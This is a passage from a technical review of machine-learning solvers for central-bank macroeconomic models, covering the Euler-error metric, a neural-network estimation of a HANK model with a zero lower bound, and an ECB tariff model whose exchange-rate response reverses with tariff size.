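The household also learned its money holdings less precisely in the trap, where they were off by 7 or 12 percent, depending on fiscal policy, compared with about 0.1 percent at the target. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm's rule of ending a practice episode once utility has almost stopped changing. In the trap, changing money holdings barely affects utility, so an episode can end well before the household has found the right amount. The model's money demand then depends partly on a stopping threshold that has no economic meaning.

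### What the Euler error measures now

Chen and colleagues use the size of the Euler residual to measure how rational the household has become. Early in training, its inflation expectations are 5 to 7 percent away from the rational ones, and later the gap nearly closes. The researchers suggest treating the stage of training as a parameter and choosing the stage at which the household best matches real people. *Artificial Intelligence in a Monetary Model*, a project summary by Chen, Joseph and colleagues, describes this as a way to "tune the rationality of agents" and carries a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the Bank's.

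In an ordinary solver, a large residual is a sign that the solution may be wrong. When a half-trained network represents people who are still learning, a large residual may be intentional, and a reviewer could not tell from its size alone whether it was intended or an error. The network's behavior also depends on its learning rate, its memory and the amount of random exploration, which nobody has measured in actual households.

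Structural reinforcement learning avoids this problem, because Yang and colleagues train until the rule stops changing and say plainly that they are not modelling human learning. By their own account, the method meets Moll's first and third criteria but not the second. Even so, the Euler error loses its usual meaning. Suppose the interest rate is 2 percent today, and that next year it will be 3 percent under one wealth distribution and 1 percent under another, equally common one. A household that sees only today's rate can do no better than save for the average. If its Euler equation would hold exactly at 2 percent, then, with next year's consumption held fixed, the residual is

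$$1 - \frac{1.03}{1.02} \approx -1\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \frac{1.01}{1.02} \approx +1\%$$

A test that uses the full distribution shows an error of 1 percent in both cases, although the solver has made no mistake. To find solver error, the reviewer has to average the residuals over all situations that look the same to the household, which here gives zero. The 1 percent measures what the household loses by not seeing the distribution. Both numbers are useful, but a single average of squared residuals mixes them.

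The proposal therefore only partly addresses opacity. Every entry in the table has a plain meaning, such as the consumption of a household with a certain wealth and income at a certain interest rate, and a reviewer can look up any entry that seems odd. But the reviewer can't look up the household's forecast, which Krusell and Smith's method expresses in four coefficients. The table contains only decisions, and the beliefs behind them are implicit in the simulated histories.

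### Keeping rational expectations and testing more states

Andreas Schaab, who also co-wrote the structural reinforcement learning paper, has since worked on a solver that keeps rational expectations. In *Equilibrium World Models*, Schaab and Scheidegger (2026) accept that households can't take in the whole distribution. A network compresses it by a factor of at least 25, and the decision rule uses the compressed version. But the program still moves the full distribution forward with the model's exact equations and computes the residuals under full rational expectations, so the Euler error keeps its old meaning.

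They mainly guard against what they call self-confirming solutions, which haven't been tested outside the solver's own simulations. They add training states by forcing a disaster or displacing the capital stock, then running the model forward for a few periods. To save time, they train a second network to approximate the expectations in the Euler equation, but they always compute the reported errors with the exact calculation, at states not used in training.

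In a small growth model with rare disasters, the wider training cut residuals in the disaster region about tenfold. Nearly all the gain came from the added states, since a version without the second network did almost as well. In a model of several countries, the new solver succeeded from nearly every random start, while the ordinary one failed from all of them. These results are encouraging for crisis scenarios, although the check covers only the kinds of stress the modeller thought to include.

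The criticism also applies to structural reinforcement learning. Its households are right about the prices they meet in simulations but may be wrong about events that rarely occur there, such as the crises and untried policies that a central bank may want to simulate.

### Policy changes that households see coming

Economists adopted rational expectations because the alternatives of the 1960s assumed that people kept making forecasting errors they could easily have corrected. Rational expectations also leaves the modeller no choice about how people forecast. People can be wrong about future prices in endless ways, and a modeller who is free to choose among them can choose one that gives a convenient result.

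Suppose inflation has been 2 percent for 50 years, and the central bank raises its target to 3 percent and achieves it at once. Households that believe the announcement and have rational expectations immediately expect 3 percent. Households that average all past quarters expect only 2.09 percent five years later. Households that give each new quarter a weight of 5 percent expect 2.64 percent by then. Moll acknowledges that learning may be slow. Any estimate of the new target's economic cost would depend heavily on the weight households give to new quarters.

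Structural reinforcement learning has no such weight, but it handles announcements poorly. In the HANK model of Yang and colleagues, firms set prices according to today's wage and productivity. If the central bank credibly announces that it will raise interest rates next year, nothing that households or firms observe changes, so inflation doesn't move until the rate does. With rational expectations, inflation would move straight away, because firms that adjust prices slowly take future inflation into account. Retraining under a permanently different policy shows how the economy behaves once everyone has adapted, but it leaves out the transition. A modeller could make announcements an additional state variable and simulate many of them, but this would require a larger table and new training for each kind of announcement.

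Moll replies that rational expectations are least believable in unfamiliar situations such as the pandemic, when even the best econometricians could not have known how prices would behave. This is a strong point against using them to describe people in a crisis, but it doesn't establish that people then look only at current prices. A bank can use the solver that needs less computation where both assumptions lead to the same path, as they nearly do in the Krusell–Smith model. If the paths differ, the bank needs evidence on how households and firms form their forecasts, because reducing solver error won't show which path to believe.

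## An estimated model of unequal households and the zero lower bound

The solvers described so far took a model's parameters, such as people's patience, as given. A central bank usually wants to estimate some of them from data, which can mean solving the model hundreds of thousands of times with different values. This used to be infeasible for a HANK model with a lower bound on interest rates. Kase, Melosi and Rottner (2025) estimated such a model in *Estimating nonlinear heterogeneous agent models with neural networks*, using four neural networks that build on one another's results. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published the paper in January 2025, and its authors include economists from the BIS, the ECB and the Bundesbank.

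### Households, firms and the interest rate rule

The model keeps rational expectations and tracks 100 households individually, much as Maliar and colleagues did with 1,000. A household's hourly earnings depend on its productivity, which receives a random shock every quarter. 90 percent of any deviation from its average carries over to the next quarter. The standard deviation of these shocks is the model's income risk. Households decide how much to work and consume. They save in government bonds and can borrow up to roughly two months' labour income.

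Firms pay a cost for changing their prices, so they change them gradually. The central bank follows the rule

$$R_t = \max\left[1,\; R\left(\frac{\Pi_t}{\Pi}\right)^{\theta_\Pi}\left(\frac{Y_t}{Y}\right)^{\theta_Y} e^{m_t}\right]$$

where $R_t$ is one plus the quarterly interest rate, $\Pi_t$ is one plus inflation, and $Y_t$ is output relative to its trend. Letters without a time subscript are the inflation target and the steady-state values of the interest rate and output. The two $\theta$s set how strongly the bank responds, and $m_t$ is a deviation from the rule. The maximum keeps the interest rate from falling below zero. Two other shocks hit the whole economy, one to people's desire to spend now and one to productivity growth.

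### Solving for every parameter value at once

Suppose an economist knows that the grain household's $\alpha$ is one third and wants to estimate its patience $\beta$. An ordinary solver finds that the household plants 32 percent of the harvest if $\beta$ is 0.96, but has to solve the model again if $\beta$ is 0.97. Kase and colleagues instead make the parameters extra inputs to the network. For the grain household, the inputs would be grain, weather and $\beta$, and every training batch would contain random values of all three. After one training run, the economist could get the rule for any $\beta$ in the chosen range almost instantly.

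Adding ten inputs to a grid with ten points per variable would make the grid ten billion times larger. The HANK model's network for economy-wide variables has five layers of 128 neurons, and the same ten inputs add only 1,280 weights to about 92,500.

The disadvantage is that the loss now averages over parameter values as well as states, so it can be low even if the solution is poor in one part of the parameter range. Nobody knows at the start of training whether the estimates will end up in that part.

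### Four networks and a particle filter

| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state | income risk, borrowing limit | steady-state interest rate and output |
| Aggregate rules | 204 states, 10 parameters | inflation, wage |
| Individual rule | the same, plus one household's own bonds and productivity | that household's working hours |
| Likelihood | 10 parameters | how probable the observed data are |

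Kase and colleagues train the steady-state network first, because the central bank's rule contains the steady-state interest rate and output, which both change with income risk and the borrowing limit. They then train the second and third networks together. The model's equations determine the remaining variables. For example, a household's hours and wage determine its consumption, and its budget then determines its bonds.

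The fourth network replaces most of the work of comparing the model with data. The likelihood is the probability that a model with given parameters would produce the data that economists observed. For a nonlinear model, they usually compute it with a particle filter:

1. Simulate many copies of the economy, called particles, each in a different state.
2. Draw new shocks for every copy, and compare its output growth, inflation and interest rate with the data for that quarter.
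3. Average how well the copies match. This gives the probability of that quarter's data.
4. Duplicate the copies that match well, drop those that match badly, and go on to the next quarter.

The filter's result is noisy because it depends on random draws, and the filter is too slow to run a million times. Kase and colleagues run it for 15,000 combinations of parameters and train the fourth network, which they call the neural network particle filter, to predict the result. The network fits a smooth surface through the noisy points. With ten parameters, 15,000 points are sparse, since a grid of that size would have fewer than three values per parameter.

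The estimation also uses a prior, a distribution of the parameter values the economists consider plausible before seeing the data. A random search then evaluates a million parameter combinations and visits each region in proportion to its probability, given the prior and the data. The median of the visited values is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent form the interval around it. The whole procedure takes about three days on one V100 graphics processor.

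### Three tests with known answers

The first test uses a linear model with one household, no lower bound and an exact solution. Its only state variable is $r^*$, the deviation of the interest rate that would keep output at its efficient level. The exact rule for the output gap, the distance of output from that level, is

$$X = \frac{1-\beta\rho}{\left[\sigma(1-\rho)+\theta_Y\right](1-\beta\rho)+\kappa(\theta_\Pi-\rho)}\; r^*$$

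where $\rho$ is the persistence of the shock, $\sigma$ describes how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly inflation responds to the output gap. The rule is a straight line in the state but curved in the parameters, so it does test whether a network can learn a family of solutions. The loss fell to about $10^{-10}$, a typical residual of 0.001 percent, and the network's curves almost coincide with the formula. Kase and colleagues also ran the particle filter with only 100 particles to make its results deliberately noisy. The likelihood network cut through the noise and peaked close to the true value of $\sigma$.

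In the second test, they used a model with one household and a lower bound, simulated 500 quarters, and estimated five parameters with both the networks and an established global method. The true value of the central bank's response to inflation was 2. The networks estimated it at 2.04, with an interval of 1.92 to 2.15, and the established method estimated it at 2.06, with an interval of 1.93 to 2.20. The two methods agreed about as well on the other four parameters.

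This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to a footnote, each method estimated from data that its own solver had generated using the same shocks and parameters. If the network's solution had been somewhat wrong, its data would have contained the same errors, and the estimates could still have been right. Giving each method the other's data would have been a much harder test.

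The third test uses the full HANK model. Kase and colleagues simulated 144 quarters and tried to recover the ten parameters used to generate them. The table shows six of these parameters, along with the later estimates from US data. The ranges in the second column follow from the published priors.

| Parameter | 90% range before seeing data | True value in test | Recovered in test | US estimate |
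|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income risk (%) | 3.4 to 6.6 | 5.00 | 4.28 (3.17 to 5.31) | 7.04 (5.67 to 8.10) |
| Response to inflation | 2.04 to 2.46 | 2.25 | 2.40 (2.25 to 2.55) | 2.43 (2.20 to 2.67) |
| Response to output | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.05) | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.00) |
| Cost of changing prices | 92 to 108 | 100 | 100 (92 to 108) | 101 (94 to 107) |
| Size of growth shocks (%) | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.36 (0.32 to 0.40) | 0.47 (0.43 to 0.53) |
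| Size of monetary shocks (%) | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | 0.15 (0.14 to 0.16) |

All the true values lie inside the intervals or at their edge. But Kase and colleagues centred every prior on the true value, so an estimator that ignored the data and returned the centre of each prior would have recovered them all exactly. The data did not change the interval for the cost of changing prices, so recovering that parameter's true value is no evidence of the solver's accuracy. Julien Pascal of the Central Bank of Luxembourg raised this problem in November 2024 when he discussed a draft, asking how much the estimates had moved in response to the data (Pascal 2024, *Discussion*).

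The data narrowed the interval for income risk but moved the estimate from 5.00 to 4.28, away from the true value. This can easily happen by chance in one sample of 144 quarters. Repeating the exercise on many simulated samples would show whether the method systematically underestimates income risk.

### The US estimates

For the United States, Kase and colleagues used data from 1990 to 2019 on output growth, inflation and an estimate of the shadow interest rate, which is the rate the Federal Reserve would have set without a lower bound. The estimated income risk of 7.04 percent per quarter implies a long-run standard deviation of about 16 percent in households' productivity. The prior mean of 5 percent would imply a standard deviation of about 11.5 percent.

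Most other parameter estimates stayed near their priors, which came from earlier models with one household. Kase and colleagues conclude that inequality and nonlinearity do not change those estimates much. The estimated cost of changing prices, however, may have stayed near its prior because the data contain little information about it. The paper's discussion doesn't mention an exception, the size of monetary shocks, whose estimate is two and a half times the prior mean, or nine prior standard deviations above it.

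The main economic finding is that the lower bound makes output more volatile, especially when incomes are riskier. Riskier incomes lead people to save more as a precaution, which lowers average interest rates. The central bank's rate then reaches zero more often, and the bank can do less to stabilise the economy. In the estimated model, output would be about 22 percent less volatile without the bound. The bound also lowers average inflation to about 0.3 percentage points below the target, a far larger effect than in the small ToTEM, which has many rule-of-thumb firms.

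The estimation used no data on individual households. Its estimate of their income risk comes from the volatility of the whole economy, because riskier incomes make the zero lower bound bind more often and the economy more volatile. The Gini coefficient for wealth is still close to the data, at 0.88 in the model and 0.84 in the data.

The model matches persistence less well. The correlation between one quarter's interest rate and the next is 0.72 in the model and 0.97 in the data. This means that a deviation from the average halves in about two quarters in the model but takes almost six years in the data. Kase and colleagues call this part of the fit "somewhat unsatisfactory". The fault is in the economic model, so a perfect solver would not remove it.

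### How errors pass along the chain

Under the heading "Compounding approximations", Pascal's discussion considers what happens to the errors when so many networks depend on one another. Some of the effects are easy to estimate. Suppose the steady-state network gives an interest rate that is 0.1 percentage points a year too high. The simulated central bank will then keep its rate too high at every level of inflation. If its response to inflation is 2.43 and we ignore its response to output, average inflation falls by $0.1/(2.43-1)$, or about 0.07 percentage points. That is nearly a quarter of the effect the paper attributes to the lower bound. Comparing average inflation with and without the bound, using the same steady-state network, would largely remove this error.

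The decision rules also contain errors. Their final loss was between 0.000001 and 0.00001, depending on how one reads the paper's notation, so a typical residual is about 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Because the model is quarterly, a residual of 0.1 percent in the Euler equation has the same effect as an error of 0.4 percentage points in the annual interest rate, which is more than the 0.3 points by which the bound lowers inflation. This doesn't show that the finding is wrong, because the errors may well cancel out across households and quarters. But the loss doesn't measure whether they cancel, and Pascal asked Kase and colleagues to publish Euler errors as well.

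Pascal also pointed out that the loss is biased, and recommended Maliar and colleagues' remedy of multiplying two independent draws. The program instead averages 100 draws before squaring, which still adds one hundredth of the variance of a single draw to the loss. If single draws have a standard deviation of 2 percent, this adds 0.000004, about as much as the entire loss. Kase and colleagues reduce the problem by pairing every shock with one of equal size and opposite sign, so that their effects cancel out. The effects cancel less well near the lower bound, where positive and negative shocks have unequal effects.

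The program also approximates the population with only 100 households, so individual luck doesn't average out completely. If it drew their shocks independently, average productivity would vary by about 1.6 percent by chance at the US estimate of income risk. This would move output by roughly 0.7 percent from one quarter to the next, as much as the model's reported volatility of output growth, so the program presumably balances the draws in some way. Whether it does is still worth checking, because any remaining noise would grow with income risk and look like the effect the paper reports. With 1,000 households, the noise would be about a third as large. Pascal suggested replacing the list of households with a count of how many are at each level of wealth, which avoids the noise altogether.

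Errors in the last network affect the estimates directly. The network predicts the logarithm of the likelihood. If its prediction is 2 too high for some combination of parameters, the random search treats that combination as $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as it should. Pascal recommended choosing more of the 15,000 points near the likely estimate and in regions where the network is uncertain. Kase and colleagues similarly suggest using a first round of estimates to narrow the parameter ranges and then training the networks again.

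### An error that cancels in the test

In the earlier example, a solver that always made the grain household plant one percentage point too little turned a true $\beta$ of 0.96 into an estimate of 0.99. Suppose the economist tests the method on data simulated with that solver. At the true $\beta$, the simulated farms plant 31 percent. The estimation then searches for the $\beta$ at which the same solver returns 31 percent, and finds 0.96. The method passes the test even though its estimate from real data is wrong.

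Scheidegger uses such a test in a teaching exercise and calls it a "self-consistency test". It can reveal mistakes in the likelihood or the random search, or show that the data contain too little information about a parameter, but it cannot detect a solver error that affects both the simulated data and the estimation.

In the HANK model, this weakness matters most for income risk. The estimation infers that parameter from how much the lower bound adds to volatility, so it relies on the decision rules near the bound. The rules have a kink there and are hardest for networks to approximate. If the networks understated the added volatility, the estimation would need more income risk to match the US data. The third test would not show this, because its simulated data would understate the volatility too.

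An independent solver would remove the circularity. None exists for the full model with all its shocks, but Kase and colleagues could solve a simpler version with another global method, simulate data from it, and estimate it with their networks. Calculating residuals separately for quarters at the lower bound would also help.

### A second steady state

Even an accurate solver may find a different equilibrium from the one the central bank has in mind. In any steady state, the interest rate is the real rate plus inflation. Take a normal interest rate of 4 percent and an inflation target of 2.5 percent, as in the calibration, so that the real rate is 1.5 percent. With a response to inflation of 2.25, and ignoring output, a steady state has to satisfy

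$$1.5 + \pi = \max\left[0,\; 4 + 2.25\,(\pi - 2.5)\right]$$

Inflation of 2.5 percent solves this equation, and so does inflation of −1.5 percent. In the second case the rule calls for an interest rate of −5 percent, but the bank can't go below zero. Savers earn no interest, yet prices fall by 1.5 percent a year, so they still receive the real return of 1.5 percent and have no reason to spend more. (In the full model, the real rate could be slightly different during deflation.)

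All the residuals are zero in both steady states. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a continuum of paths also starts near the target and drifts towards the low-inflation trap. In the growth model, running a wrong solution forward exposed the error because capital never settled down. On these paths the economy does settle down, so the same check would not exclude them. The choice of equilibrium can change conclusions about policy at the zero lower bound, including estimates of fiscal multipliers.

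Research on learning offers one argument for focusing on a single equilibrium. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) shows that in a simple model, under certain conditions, people who gradually update their forecasts can reach at most one of the rational expectations solutions. However, Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learner could also stay near the trap when it started there.

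A lower bound can also leave a model with no equilibrium. If bad shocks are large and persistent enough, people expect deflation, which raises the real interest rate, reduces spending and causes more deflation in a spiral that never settles. Training still produces decision rules when no equilibrium exists. The loss should stay high for those parameter values, but because it is averaged over the whole range, the high values may go unnoticed.

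Kase and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about whether equilibria exist and are unique in nonlinear models of this kind. They check the known conditions for linear versions, but these can't rule out a second steady state at the zero lower bound. They also limit the range of shocks to avoid cases without an equilibrium.

They also introduce the bound gradually. With $R^n_t$ for the interest rate that the rule prescribes, the program uses

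$$R_t = \max\left[R^n_t,\,1\right] + a\,\min\left[R^n_t-1,\,0\right]$$

and lowers $a$ from 1 to 0 during training. If the rule prescribes −2 percent, the interest rate is −2 percent at first, −1 percent when $a$ is one half, and zero at the end. The purpose is to make training more stable, but it probably also selects the equilibrium. Training begins in an economy without a bound, where the deflationary steady state doesn't exist, and tends to follow the solution it has already found. This is a sensible choice for a central bank whose target people believe. It also means that the estimation has to attribute any spell of deflationary expectations in the US data to shocks or to parameters such as income risk.

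### The larger model of November 2025

The three economists presented an extension at a Bank of Spain conference in November 2025. Their slides, *Estimating Nonlinear Heterogeneous Agents Models with Neural Networks* (Kase, Melosi and Rottner, 2025), answer some of Pascal's criticisms by showing the distribution of residuals for a larger HANK model and comparing individual decisions in economies with 100 and 1,000 households.

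They also compare the networks with a trusted method for a HANK model that is nearly linear. The two methods gave similar responses to an economy-wide shock. The slides note a poor approximation of the decision rules "at very unlikely states". Errors in those states hardly affect an average, but a stress scenario may push many households into them. Unlike the earlier HANK test, this comparison uses an independent solution, but because the model is nearly linear, the result is little evidence of accuracy at the lower bound.

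For the larger model, Kase and colleagues estimate 21 parameters from 262 simulated quarters. They write that the estimates closely match the true values, and most do. However, the estimate of the central bank's response to inflation is 2.317 when the true value is 2.0, and the estimate of its response to output is 0.397 when the true value is 0.25. These estimates are about four and five reported standard deviations from the truth, although the priors again pulled them towards it. If the reported uncertainty were right, about one of the 21 parameters should be more than two standard deviations off, but five are. The problem is probably in the likelihood step, since an error in the decision rules would have affected the simulated data as well. A bank that used these estimates would overestimate its past response to output by about 60 percent and be too confident in that estimate.

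No central bank appears to use the estimated model for its forecasts or decisions. Central Banking's *AI can solve more complex economic models*, a trade press report on the January paper, notes that central banks have rarely adopted models of this type for policy, partly because solving and estimating them takes a lot of computation. Kase and colleagues have published code for the linear example that runs in a web browser, and a step-by-step guide to some of the other applications.

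## The ECB tariff model in which the exchange rate changes direction

A neural network's errors tend to be largest in states the model economy rarely visits, and a very large tariff pushes the economy into such a state. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel trained a network to solve a two-country model and simulated tariffs of 1 and 10 percent on one country's imports. The tariff-imposing country's currency appreciates after the 1 percent tariff, as textbooks predict, but depreciates after the 10 percent tariff. Second-order perturbation, the usual way to add some curvature to a linear solution, gives an appreciation in both cases.

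In their policy brief *When tariffs flip the textbook*, Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel (2026) explain why the direction of the exchange rate matters to the country whose exports face the tariff. If its currency falls, its imports cost more but its exporters recover some competitiveness, whereas a rise makes imports cheaper but gives exporters no such relief. A central bank that gets the sign wrong could therefore respond in the wrong direction, whichever of the two methods is mistaken.

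### Four phases of training

Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel train the network in four phases, starting from the steady state:

1. **Anchoring.** The network learns to return the steady-state values of consumption, working hours and so on. The model's equations play no part yet.
2. **Exploration.** The program draws states at random from a wider range around the steady state. The equations now enter the loss, but the program sets next quarter's shocks to zero.
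3. **Simulation.** The states come from simulating the economy with the current network and random shocks. Households still act as if no further shocks will come.
4. **Expectations.** At each simulated state, the program draws several possible shocks for the next quarter and averages the Euler equation over them.

Households therefore take account of risk only in the last phase. In a test on a small growth model with variable working hours, the loss was near 0.0000001 at the end of the third phase. It rose to about 0.00001 at the start of the fourth and stayed there for 50,000 steps. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel attribute this floor to the limited number of draws. This explanation is consistent with the bias that comes from squaring a simulated average.

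They checked the test model against Dynare, a standard software package for solving DSGE models. They used its perfect-foresight method, which solves the full nonlinear equations for the path after a shock but assumes that everyone knows no other shock will follow. The responses were close, but consumption was slightly lower in the network's solution, which they interpret as saving against risk. A second-order perturbation also includes the effect of risk, so comparing the network's solution with it would show whether the gap is the right size.

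### Which network designs worked

The test model was also used to compare 36 network designs, with two to seven layers, 32 to 128 neurons per layer, and three different weights on a penalty that keeps the network close to the steady state. Thirty-two of the designs ended with a loss between 0.000008 and 0.000015. This corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.3 percent, or about 0.03 percent if the program keeps the Euler equation in units of capital, as it appears in the paper.

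All four designs that failed had seven layers. Three produced no final solution, and one ended with a loss of 13.3. Depth alone doesn't explain the failures, because all three designs with seven layers of 32 neurons converged, with losses slightly below 0.00001.

Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel recommend two or three layers of 32 neurons as the most accurate choice and the one that needs the least computation. Their results support the claim about computation better than the claim about accuracy. The lowest loss came from five layers of 128 neurons, after a single step of the fourth phase. All 14 successful runs that left this phase early had losses just below 0.00001, which suggests that the program stopped training at that threshold. If so, the losses are similar because of the stopping rule, and they are weak evidence of how accurate each design could become.

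Beck and colleagues had already tried 576 combinations of design and training method on a similar growth model. The most accurate had one hidden layer of only 16 neurons, and the size of the training steps mattered a great deal. They then trained that design ten times and published the spread of its errors. Beck and colleagues also complain that most published studies understate the difficulty by showing only the networks that trained successfully. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel, to their credit, published their failures too.

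In work from Luxembourg, a neural network's Euler errors near the steady state were about ten times those of a linear solution, and they were smaller only when capital was more than one standard deviation from the steady state. If the same holds for the tariff model, perturbation is the better guide to the 1 percent tariff, and the network may be more accurate for the 10 percent tariff.

The tariff model's network, which has five layers of 64 neurons, doesn't follow the paper's recommendation. That design converged on the test model with every penalty weight, but a network with two more layers of the same width failed with every weight.

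### The results for the two tariffs

The model has two countries of equal size, Home and Foreign, with the same parameters. Each has one kind of household, prices that adjust slowly, and its own central bank. Imports make up 15 percent of each country's spending. Home puts a tariff on imports from Foreign, and the tariff halves every quarter.

| Home's response | 1% tariff | 10% tariff |
|---|---|---|
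| Nominal exchange rate, first quarter | appreciates 1.5% | depreciates 2% |
| Nominal exchange rate, later | appreciation reaches 2.7% | depreciation peaks at nearly 12%, around the second year |
| Inflation, first quarter | −2% | +1.1% |
| Consumption, first quarter | +0.75% | −1.85% |
| Consumption, long run | about +0.13% | about +0.13% |

In a linear model, every number in the right-hand column would be ten times the number to its left. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel attribute the reversals to two forces. A small tariff strengthens the currency mainly because Home's households switch to Home's goods, but a large one reduces demand so much that the central bank eases policy, which weakens the currency.

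They cite Lindé and Pescatori (2019), *The Macroeconomic Effects of Trade Tariffs*, for the textbook result that a tariff strengthens the currency of the country imposing it. That paper can't be used to check whether the exchange rate changes direction at large tariffs, because its import-price equations are linear approximations. In its model, a tariff lowers output in both countries, even when the tariff is temporary, but in the network's solution, Home's output rises by 0.75 percent in the first quarter of the small tariff before dipping slightly below normal.

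### Checking the small tariff first

The large tariff is the more striking result, but the small one is easier to check because perturbation should be accurate there.

Some of the small tariff's effects are surprisingly big. With an import share of 15 percent, a 1 percent tariff directly raises consumer prices by about 0.15 percent, and a 1.5 percent appreciation lowers them by about 0.23 percent, so the two effects nearly cancel. For consumer prices to fall by 2 percent, Home's firms would have to cut their own prices by about 2.3 percent in a quarter when their output rises. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel attribute the deflation to cheaper imports, but imports are too small a share of spending to cause it alone. Foreign's output falls by 1.6 percent, although the direct loss of sales to Home is only about 0.2 percent of its output. The rest of the economy can amplify a shock, but a perturbation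 solution should show such amplification close to the steady state.

The paper's comparison of the two methods gives a further clue. It subtracts each method's response to the small tariff from its response to the large one. For consumption in the first quarter, the network's difference is −1.85 − 0.75, or −2.6 points. Perturbation's difference has the same sign and is between a third and a half as large, so it is roughly −0.9 to −1.3 points. This leaves two possibilities:

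- Perturbation agrees with the network that consumption rises by 0.75 percent after the small tariff. Its response to the large tariff is then between −0.1 and −0.6 percent, so perturbation finds the reversal in consumption too.
- Perturbation's responses are roughly proportional to the tariff. It then has consumption falling by 0.10 to 0.14 percent after the small tariff, and the two methods disagree where perturbation ought to be reliable.

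The same calculation for inflation, which again assumes proportional responses, gives a rise of 0.11 to 0.17 percent after the 1 percent tariff. This is close to the direct effect of 0.15 percent and far from the network's −2 percent. The appendix plots perturbation's responses to both the 1 percent and 10 percent tariffs, so a reader can compare the curves for the smaller tariff first.

A constant error in the network could create a reversal that is not in the model. Suppose true inflation rises by 0.34 points for every point of tariff, and the network's first-quarter inflation is always 2.34 points too low. The network's output would then be −2 percent for the small tariff and +1.1 percent for the large one, as in the table, although the true responses are both positive and proportional to the tariff.

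The steady-state penalty is a good argument against this explanation. It should prevent such an error, since a miss of 2.34 points would add about 0.0005 to the loss, some fifty times the final loss in the test model. Still, the explanation is very easy to check by starting the economy at the steady state, running the network with no tariff, and subtracting that path from the other two. If the reversals remain, a fixed error isn't the cause.

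Another quick test uses the model's symmetry. When the tariff is zero, swapping the two countries' capital, past prices and interest rates should swap their decisions almost exactly, with a slight difference because only Home might impose a tariff in future. After the small tariff, Foreign's inflation stays about 0.2 percent higher and Home's currency keeps appreciating long after most of the tariff has gone. The swap would show whether the network produces different decisions for two identical countries.

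### Does the training cover a 10 percent tariff?

The tariff shock has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the 10 percent tariff is a ten-standard-deviation shock. Tariffs fade slowly and overlap, which makes their long-run standard deviation slightly larger, about 1.15 points. Even in a hundred million independent quarters, the highest tariff would typically be only about 6.5 percent. The third and fourth phases, which use simulated states, therefore almost certainly never include a 10 percent tariff.

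In the earlier phases, Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel widened the range of sampled states for the tariff model from 5 to 20 percent around the steady state. This range covers the experiment if 20 percent means 20 percentage points for the tariff. If it means 20 percent of the steady-state tariff, which is zero, the range includes no tariff other than zero.

The paper also places this widening in the phase that teaches the network the steady state. That phase does not use the model's equations, so a network trained on a 10 percent tariff would learn to respond as if there were no tariff. The second phase does use the equations, and the pseudo-code in the appendix draws its states from a wider range than in the first. It could therefore teach a sensible response to a 10 percent tariff, though one that leaves out risk. But later training on ordinary states changes the same weights and could spoil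 that response without raising the loss, because the loss no longer includes states with such a large tariff.

The appendix plots the training loss for each phase but doesn't report residuals along the path that follows the large tariff, and the policy brief adds no accuracy test for this model. Computing these residuals would take very little time because the network is already trained. They matter most in the first two or three quarters, when the tariff is 10, 5 and 2.5 percent.

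A stronger test would be to retrain the network with some simulations starting from a 10 percent tariff, much as Schaab and Scheidegger force disasters into their training. The standard deviation of future shocks should stay at 1 point, because raising it would change the model by making households expect larger tariffs. If several networks trained this way from different random weights all show the depreciation, poor coverage is no longer a likely explanation.

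### An independent solution

Dynare's perfect-foresight method could test the reversal without a neural network. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel used it for the growth model but not for the tariffs, arguing that it leaves out uncertainty about future trade policy. That limitation matters for some questions, but their explanation of the reversal depends on the size of the tariff and not on risk, so a perfect-foresight path should show it too. The network from the end of the third phase also leaves out future shocks, so its results could be compared directly with Dynare's. If both show a depreciation at 10 percent, the case for the reversal would be much stronger.

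Higher-order perturbation is another option. The abstract states that local methods cannot reproduce the nonlinear effects "even at higher orders", but the comparison stops at the second. A second-order solution can in principle reverse a sign. If $x$ is the tariff in percent, the curve

$$-1.69\,x + 0.19\,x^2$$

gives a first-quarter exchange rate response of −1.5 percent at $x = 1$ and about +2 percent at $x = 10$, where a minus sign means appreciation. Second-order perturbation misses the reversal because the model's curvature at the steady state isn't that strong. If stronger curvature appears only further away, third- and fourth-order terms should begin to pick it up, provided that 10 percent is close enough for such approximations to work.

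The paper mentions a kink in firms' pricing decisions, but the equations in its appendix are smooth. The cost of changing prices is quadratic, and interest rates have no lower bound. The exchange rate's response should therefore change gradually as the tariff rises from 1 to 10 percent. A plot of the response across that range would show whether it does, and at what tariff the response changes sign.

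### Do the numbers add up?

The model's equations determine the real exchange rate, which is the price of Foreign's basket of goods relative to Home's. The nominal exchange rate follows from an identity:

$$\text{nominal depreciation} = \text{real depreciation} + \text{Home inflation} - \text{Foreign inflation}$$

For the small tariff, Home's prices fall by 2 percent and then rise by 0.8 percent, while Foreign's rise by about 0.2 percent a quarter. After two years, the gap between the two price levels is close to the 2.7 percent appreciation.

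For the large tariff, the real exchange rate soon returns close to its starting point, so a nominal depreciation of 12 percent requires Home's prices to rise by 12 percent relative to Foreign's within about two years. Home's inflation starts at 1.1 percent and fades. If it fell by 25 percent each quarter, Home's prices would rise by 4.4 percent in total, and Foreign's would have to fall by 7 or 8 percent. This is possible in a country that has just lost much of its export market, and a plot of Foreign's inflation after the large tariff would show whether it happens. Solver errors in inflation also accumulate in the nominal exchange rate. An error of 0.3 points in the inflation gap, in the same direction every quarter, grows to 2.4 percent in two years.

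The explanation based on monetary easing raises a similar question. In the first quarter, the central bank's rule changes the quarterly interest rate by approximately

$$0.2 \times (1.5 \times \text{inflation} + 0.125 \times \text{output})$$

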